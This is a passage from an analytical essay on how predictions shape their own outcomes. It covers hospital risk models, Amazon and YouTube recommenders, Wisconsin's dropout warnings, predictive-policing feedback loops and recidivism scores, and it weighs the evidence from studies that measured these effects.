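Treatment effects are hard to estimate from ordinary records. Doctors often give the strongest treatments to the sickest patients, so a treatment that saves lives can appear to kill people. Analysts can correct for this only if the records contain everything that influenced both the choice of treatment and the outcome. In the pneumonia example, if hospitals had sent every asthmatic to intensive care, no amount of data from those hospitals would show how asthmatics fare at home. Large randomized trials provide better data, but they must also record enough about each patient to show who benefits.

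### Trials and held-out patients

A hospital can also test the model as if it were a treatment. In a cluster-randomized trial, researchers randomly choose some wards, hospitals or teams to use the model, and compare their patients' outcomes with those of the others. Van Amsterdam and colleagues consider this the best way to establish whether a model is safe to use. The trial measures whether patients do better, so researchers don't have to infer benefit or harm from a change in AUC. In the two-group example, survival would be 35% in wards that used the model and 45% in wards that treated everyone. About 375 patients in each arm would give an 80% chance of detecting that difference if patients were randomized individually. A cluster trial needs more because patients in the same ward tend to have similar outcomes.

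Balcarcel and colleagues object that such trials are often expensive and can take years, by which time the model or the patients may have changed. Results from one hospital may also be a poor guide to another where doctors respond to the model differently. These are good reasons not to repeat a full trial after every small update, but the case for never running one is weaker.

Liley and colleagues suggest continuing part of the experiment after the model is released. The hospital would randomly select some patients for whom it never calculates a score, then train the next model on their outcomes. This resembles the counterfactual oracle, which is trained only on answers that nobody reads. The held-out patients still receive ordinary care, so their outcomes show the risk without the score, not the risk without any treatment. Their doctors may also have learned from other patients' scores,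 in which case the model would still affect the held-out patients' outcomes.

If the model works, the held-out patients miss its benefit. Suppose a hospital sees 2,000 patients a year whose risk of septic shock falls from 40% to 10% when staff act on a warning. Holding out 5% of them would leave 100 patients without warnings and lead to about 30 additional cases of shock. This would be hard to justify once the hospital knew that the warnings worked. Before then, nobody can say whether the held-out patients are losing a benefit or avoiding a harm, so the ethical case for holding patients out is strongest when the model is new. The hospital could hold out fewer patients as evidence of benefit accumulates, but if it stops entirely, later updates to the model will again be based only on outcomes that the model has influenced.

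A third proposal from Liley and colleagues is to leave the score unchanged and adjust what doctors do in response to it. If the hospital specifies and records the treatment for each score, analysts can account for that treatment when they estimate patients' risks, without withholding the score from anyone. This works best when the records include everything that doctors changed. Software that prescribes treatment may face stricter regulation than software that only reports a risk.

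### Monitoring and regulation

Regulators have focused more on whether a model stays accurate than on whether patients do better. In 2019 the US Food and Drug Administration proposed a "total life cycle" approach, which would let developers update an approved model if they monitored its performance. Liley and colleagues said this approach could be seriously flawed, because an update can introduce the bias that monitoring is supposed to detect. When they wrote, countries in the European Union treated an updated score as a new product that needed its own evaluation, which is slower but makes careless retraining less likely.

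Van Amsterdam and colleagues reviewed later guidance, including the American agency's principles from 2021 and 2023 and a 2023 paper from the European Medicines Agency. They found that the monitoring it recommends still mostly concerns predictive performance. Balcarcel and colleagues write that TRIPOD+AI, a guideline for reporting research on prediction models, does not require researchers to say how a model's predictions and the resulting treatments might affect its later performance. They want future rules to include regular audits and recalibration. Recalibration helps only if it takes treatment into account. Otherwise, the recalibrated model predicts a lower risk of shock because treatment prevented some cases.

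A hospital that has already deployed a model without a trial can still learn something from a change in the model's AUC. Van Amsterdam and colleagues provide a table for interpreting the change, which requires knowing whether doctors used to treat everyone or no one, and whether they now treat only patients with good forecasts or only those with bad ones. If doctors used to treat everyone and now treat only patients with good forecasts, a higher AUC means that the untreated patients are doing worse. If they used to treat no one and now treat patients with good forecasts, a higher AUC means that the treated patients are doing better. The table is valid only under the theorem's assumptions, and van Amsterdam and colleagues do not recommend it for evaluating new models.

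Tracking deaths and complications directly is safer than relying on the AUC, but simply comparing outcomes before and after deployment can also mislead, because survival might improve for other reasons, such as a new drug or a milder flu season. Vaid and colleagues recommend that hospitals record which patients' care a prediction has influenced. Balcarcel and colleagues would also measure how often staff follow a model's recommendations. A sepsis alert that seems to exaggerate the risk is probably inaccurate if staff usually ignore it. If they usually act on it, they may have prevented the cases of shock it predicted.

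## Records from recommenders, schools and policing

Most companies, schools and police departments never run a trial of the predictions they use. Researchers who work from their records need another way to estimate what would have happened without the prediction, such as a chance event or a cutoff that causes nearly identical people to be treated differently.

### Clicks that would have happened anyway

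*Estimating the Causal Impact of Recommendation Systems from Observational Data* (Sharma, Hofman and Watts, 2015) estimates how many page visits Amazon's recommendations cause. Counting clicks overestimates this number. For example, a shopper looking at winter gloves may click on a recommended hat when they already wanted one and would have searched for it. Sharma and colleagues call this a convenience click. A causal click takes the shopper to a page they would not otherwise have visited.

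The study used nine months of browsing records from 2.1 million people who had installed a toolbar and agreed to share their history. Amazon's web addresses showed whether each visitor had reached a product through a recommendation or by another route, such as a search. About 30% of product visits came through recommendations.

To separate clicks caused by recommendations from clicks by people who would have found the product anyway, Sharma and colleagues looked for products whose visits suddenly rose to at least five times their usual level. If interest in the recommended products stays the same during the surge, the recommendations caused the additional clicks on them. But interest in those products can rise too. When the writer George Saunders promoted a new book on television, viewers may have become curious about his older books as well, and would have found those without Amazon's help.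 The researchers therefore kept only the surges during which direct visits to the recommended products stayed fairly steady, about 4,300 in total.

Suppose the gloves' page normally gets 100 visits a day and 12 clicks on recommendations. One day it gets 1,000 visits and 39 clicks, while direct visits to the recommended products don't change. The 900 extra visitors made 27 extra clicks, a rate of 3%. At that rate, the usual 100 visitors would make three causal clicks, so the other nine of their 12 clicks are convenience clicks. These figures are invented, but they match the study's averages. At least 75% of the recommendation clicks would probably have happened anyway.

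If the estimate applies to all of Amazon's recommendations, they cause about 8% of product visits instead of 30%. Similarly, recommendations raised page views by 5% to 9% in a randomized experiment on a Latin American shopping site.

The estimate may not hold for all of Amazon. Surges mostly involved popular products, ebooks were overrepresented, and people who arrived in a surge may browse differently from regular visitors. The study also covered only the list of items that other customers had bought, which Amazon did not personalize. Requiring steady demand favored products with less interesting recommendations, which lowers the estimate. But if Amazon removed every recommendation, shoppers would probably search more, so Sharma and colleagues regard a quarter as an upper limit on the causal share. Convenience clicks have some value because they save people a search.

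A company that credits its recommender with every click rewards it for recommending things shoppers would have found anyway. Suppose a recommended hat gets 20 clicks, 18 of them from people who would have found it anyway, and a recommended hand warmer gets 6 clicks, only one of them from such a person. The hat gets more clicks, but recommending it adds only two visits, while recommending the hand warmer adds five. An adviser gets credit for a needless warning in the same way. A log of purchases that followed an AI assistant's suggestions would have the same flaw unless the company sometimes withheld the suggestions for comparison.

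### Following YouTube's recommendations

Critics have accused YouTube of leading viewers toward extreme political videos. Viewing records can't settle this, because they don't show what the site recommended. Researchers have also used automated accounts that follow recommendations, but these don't show what a real person would have watched instead. Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues (2023) combined the two methods in *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots*.

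Four automated accounts, or bots, each watched the same 60 videos from a real person's history, so YouTube had the same information about all of them. One bot then watched the next 60 videos the person had chosen. The other three each followed a simple rule, playing either the top sidebar video, a random sidebar video or a random homepage video. The researchers repeated this for 125 people, deliberately including 93 whose news viewing was mostly far-right, although such histories made up only about 1% of the full sample.

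On average, the bots that followed recommendations watched videos that were less partisan than those the real person had watched. The difference was small for centrists and larger for people with more far-right content in their history. It stayed about the same over the 60 videos. Homepage recommendations were the most moderate.

In a second experiment, bots with a far-right history switched to moderate videos. Far-right recommendations almost disappeared from the sidebar within 30 videos, whether the bot had previously watched 30 far-right videos or 120. They lasted longer on the homepage, especially for bots that had watched 120.

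These results are good evidence that following YouTube's recommendations for a few dozen videos has not usually pushed people toward extremes since the site changed its algorithm in 2019. They tell us less about how people came to prefer far-right videos. The real viewers may have chosen some of their videos because YouTube recommended them, so the bot that copied them represents what people watch through their usual mix of choices and recommendations, rather than what they would watch without a recommender. Bots also have no tastes to change, so the experiment could not detect the gradual drift in interests that is built into some simulations.

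### Wisconsin's dropout warnings

By 2015, more than half of American public schools had a system that predicted which students might drop out. Wisconsin ran its Dropout Early Warning System from 2012 to 2023, according to *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025). The system estimated each public middle school student's chance of graduating from high school on time, using more than 40 features, including test scores, family income and race. It labeled about 11% of students high risk and 6% moderate risk, and the state advised schools to attend to the high-risk group first. Students labeled high risk were supposed to get help and graduate, which would make the prediction wrong.

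In *Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools*, Perdomo, Britton and colleagues (2023) examined the records of about 215,000 students. The students' risk labels predicted on-time graduation well. About 97% of low-risk students graduated on time, compared with 83% of moderate-risk students and fewer than 70% of high-risk students.

The scores underestimated students' chances of graduating, by too much for successful warnings to be the main reason. White students with a predicted chance of about 35% graduated about 80% of the time, so the warnings would have had to more than double their graduation rate to explain the gap. The errors also differed by race, since non-White students who graduated at the same 80% rate had scores of about 60%. A school that helped the lowest-scoring students first would therefore have put the White students ahead, even though both groups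 were equally likely to drop out.

To estimate the effect of the labels, Perdomo and colleagues used the cutoffs between them. For most students, a predicted chance below about 75.5% led to a high-risk label, and one above about 81.5% led to a low-risk label. A student at 75.4% and another at 75.6% are almost alike, but only one is labeled high risk. If graduation rates jump at the cutoff, the label is the likely cause. Economists call this method a regression discontinuity design. The researchers compared students within one percentage point of each cutoff, in districts that checked the system at least once a year:

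| Change of label | Estimated change in graduation rate | 95% confidence interval | Students compared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low to moderate risk | +2.2 points | −2.7 to +7.1 | 2,746 |
| Moderate to high risk | +4.8 points | −2.0 to +11.6 | 1,888 |

The data are consistent with no effect, but also with a large one. A gain of five points is about the difference between a school at the 35th percentile for graduation and one at the 85th. The comparison also can't measure effects on students far from the cutoffs. If the system's scores influenced students, they might help to predict graduation even after accounting for all the features used to compute them. Perdomo and colleagues tested this, but the result was also inconclusive.

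Some former students worried that the labels could do harm. In The Markup's *Takeaways from Our Investigation into Wisconsin's Racially Inequitable Dropout Algorithm* (2023), Kennise Perry, who thought her schools had probably considered her high risk, said of labeled students, "you're not even giving them a chance". If a high-risk label discouraged students or their teachers, graduation rates should fall at the cutoff. The estimate is a rise, and the interval includes a fall of at most about two points. The labels could still have harmed some students while helping others.

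The results may have been weak partly because schools often did little with the predictions. About a third of districts did not regularly log in to see them. The state set no rules for how schools should respond to a score and kept no systematic record of what they did, according to *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems*. Without that record, nobody can tell whether students received help that didn't work or received no help at all.

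Randomized trials of similar systems have also had modest results. In a trial with 73 schools in three Midwestern states, chronic absence fell slightly after a year, but Perdomo and colleagues report no effect on suspensions or low grades. *Unpacking the "Black Box" of AI in Education* (2023) reports that course failure also fell.

Perdomo and colleagues argue that Wisconsin already knew which students needed help but lacked effective ways to help them, so better predictions of individual students would not have helped much. They trained one model on all the features and another only on facts about schools and districts. Of the 11% of students the first model scored lowest, 61% graduated on time, compared with 68% for the second model. If help raised each student's chance of graduating by five percentage points, helping either group would produce about 360 more graduates a year. The simpler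 model would overlook struggling students in good schools, but it would direct help to places where many students need it. Five high schools account for 10% of the state's dropouts.

### How patrols create the records that justify more patrols

Schools record whether each student graduates, whatever anyone predicted, but police patrols sent to a predicted hotspot add to the records used for the next forecast. Suppose an officer has a 10% chance of finding a crime on any visit to either of two neighborhoods, and the department sends 90 of every 100 patrols to the first. It will record about nine crimes there and one in the second. A program trained on those records will keep predicting more crime in the first neighborhood and will seem to be right, although crime is the same in both.

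In *To predict and serve?* (2016), Kristian Lum and William Isaac tested this idea on drug crime in Oakland, California, using an algorithm published by PredPol, which sold crime-prediction software to police departments. To estimate where drug use occurred, they combined a national health survey with a simulated population that matched the city's demographics. Estimated drug use was spread fairly evenly, but drug arrests were about 200 times more common in two largely non-White, low-income areas than elsewhere. The algorithm would have sent police mostly to areas that were already overrepresented in the records. Black residents would have experienced targeted policing at about twice the rate of White residents, although estimated drug use was similar for both groups.

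Lum and Isaac then assumed that extra patrols would increase recorded crime by 20% wherever the algorithm sent them, and added those crimes to its data. The gap in predicted crime between targeted and untargeted places kept growing. The initial records were real, but the patrols and the added crimes were simulated.

Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2017), in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, modeled such a loop as an urn holding balls of two colors, with one color for each neighborhood. Each day, an officer draws a ball at random, visits the matching neighborhood and puts the ball back. If the officer finds a crime, they add another ball of the same color. When both neighborhoods have the same crime rate, each one's share of patrols settles at a random level that depends on the starting balls and early luck. When the chance of finding a crime is 10% in one neighborhood and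 11% in the other, the second eventually gets all the patrols, although it has only 52% of the crime.

Reports from residents weaken the loop, because people call the police whether or not an officer is nearby. For the same two neighborhoods, Ensign and colleagues' formula gives these results if reports reflect the true crime rates:

| Weight of residents' reports in the data | Share of patrols sent to the 11% neighborhood |
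|---|---|
| None | 100% |
| 10% | 62% |
| 50% | 54% |
| 100% | 52% |

The extreme result therefore depends on using only crimes that officers discover. But Ensign and colleagues suspect that their assumption about reports is too favorable, since people in some areas report less. In their simulations of PredPol's own algorithm, predictions varied widely between runs even with many reports.

They also propose a correction in which the department leaves more of a neighborhood's discovered crimes out of the training data the more often officers visit it. In the example with 90 and 10 patrols, each of the nine crimes from the first neighborhood would have a 10% chance of being kept, and the single crime from the second would have a 90% chance. On average, that leaves 0.9 crimes from each, which matches their equal crime rates. In the simulations, this brought patrols close to the right shares.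 The method works for the same reason as dividing an adviser's score by the probability of the chosen option. Both require every option to be chosen sometimes, which here means that officers must make some visits to every neighborhood.

### Replies from PredPol and its founders

PredPol told Mic that it excluded drug crimes from its predictions because police can enforce drug laws selectively (*Crime-prediction tool PredPol amplifies racially biased policing, study shows*). Lum answered in *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias*, published by the human rights research group HRDAG, that she and Isaac chose to study drug crime because health surveys provide an independent measure of it. She added that crime reports from the public are also biased, since communities differ in how readily they call the police.

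Differences in reporting would bias a forecast of burglary, but extra patrols would not necessarily worsen that bias, because victims usually report burglaries themselves. The Oakland study is therefore better evidence about crimes that police discover than about the crimes PredPol said it predicted.

Another objection was that people don't always use drugs at home, so a map of where users live may not match where drug crimes happen. Lum replied that most drug use takes place indoors, in homes or social settings. The simulated feedback loop also doesn't depend on that map, because it starts with police records and adds crimes wherever patrols go.

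PredPol's founders also examined data from field trials in Los Angeles. According to The Markup (2021), they found that the overall arrest rate for people of color was about the same whether the software or human analysts chose the hotspots. This helps a department choose between the two, but it doesn't rule out a feedback loop. Analysts often work from the same police records as the software, as Lum and Isaac point out, so both could send patrols to the wrong places. To find out whether they do, researchers would need to send some patrols to random locations, or compare the records with a local survey of crime victims.

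An independent measure can expose this kind of error. Google Flu Trends, a service that estimated flu cases from internet searches, overestimated them from 2011 to 2014. Lum and Isaac write that many people blame changes to Google's recommendation systems, which began suggesting flu-related searches to people who didn't have flu. The error was discovered because health agencies count flu cases in other ways. Police departments rarely have a separate count of local crime to check their predictions against.

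### Risk scores that may cause reoffending

A patrol forecast can seem correct without any change in crime. In Khosrowi and van Basshuysen's example, by contrast, a defendant's risk score leads to new crimes. Their argument holds only if a high score makes prison more likely or sentences longer, and if prison makes people more likely to reoffend.

Khosrowi and van Basshuysen cite the case of Eric Loomis as evidence that risk scores affect sentences. A Wisconsin judge mentioned Loomis's high score on COMPAS, a commercial risk-assessment tool, when refusing him probation. The court later said it would have imposed the same sentence without considering the score. Khosrowi and van Basshuysen reply that it should also have asked what sentence it would have imposed if the score had been low. But they acknowledge that judges often depart from such tools' recommendations.

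Some studies have found more reoffending among people sent to prison than among similar people who received other sentences. People sent to prison can lose their jobs, homes and family ties, and can meet other offenders there. These comparisons could exaggerate prison's effect if judges imprison people who seem more dangerous for reasons that the records omit.

If both claims are true, a meaningless trait can become a real predictor of crime. Khosrowi and van Basshuysen use blue hair as an example. Suppose 40% of people reoffend after prison and 30% after probation, whatever their hair color. If judges imprison 80% of defendants with blue hair and 40% of the others, then 38% of the blue-haired defendants will reoffend, compared with 34% of the others. A tool trained on those records will correctly rate blue-haired defendants as riskier, giving judges another reason to imprison them. Khosrowi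 and van Basshuysen therefore want tools to give a separate prediction for each possible sentence. In this example, both groups would then get the same predictions.

They offer the argument as a proof of concept and do not identify a defendant it happened to. The average effect could also be small, because it depends on both steps. If a high score raises the chance of prison by 10 percentage points, and prison raises the chance of reoffending by 10 points, a high score raises the chance of reoffending by only one point. Someone checking the tool's accuracy would probably miss that, although it would mean 100 more people reoffending for every 10,000 with high scores. A low score can have the opposite effect by keeping someone out of prison.

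### Predictions as commands

The philosopher Carissa Véliz (2026) argues more broadly, in *The Future Doesn’t Get Predicted — It Gets Produced*, that most predictions contain "veiled orders". When a technology executive predicts that a product will be the most important in history, people who believe it buy the product and help make the prediction true. In an interview with Lawfare, Véliz drew on the philosopher J. L. Austin's point that some sentences perform an action instead of describing the world. For example, an official marries two people by declaring them married. According to Penguin's (2026) summary of Véliz's book *Prophecy*, predictions about humans tend to be self-fulfilling.

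Some predictions do come with orders, but these can be orders to prevent the predicted outcome, so predictions that work as commands don't necessarily tend to fulfill themselves. In 2013, a Chicago police commander visited Robert McDaniel, a 22-year-old with no violent criminal record, and warned him not to commit any more crimes. The department had put McDaniel on a list of about 400 people it expected to be involved in violence. Wisconsin's high-risk label was likewise an instruction to schools to keep students from dropping out.

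People also ignore predictions or act as they would have anyway. Many Wisconsin districts did not look at the dropout scores, and most of the Amazon shoppers would have found the recommended products themselves. YouTube's heaviest far-right viewers watched more partisan videos than the site recommended. Véliz accepts that predictions can fail, citing camera glasses that did not sell. She says that predictions fulfill themselves only if people believe them and act accordingly. Bauer and Gill's experiment supports this account, because people's behavior moved toward scores that were false.

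The policing example fits less well. A patrol forecast can confirm itself even if residents don't believe it, and they may not know it exists.

*Performative Power in Science* (van Basshuysen) holds that a prediction may change its target a lot, a little or not at all, depending on how many people it reaches, whether they accept it and how relevant it is to them. This account fits the records better than a general tendency toward self-fulfillment, as long as those people include officials with power over the outcome. For example, a judge can imprison a defendant who disputes the score, and a dropout list has no effect if the school counselor never opens it.
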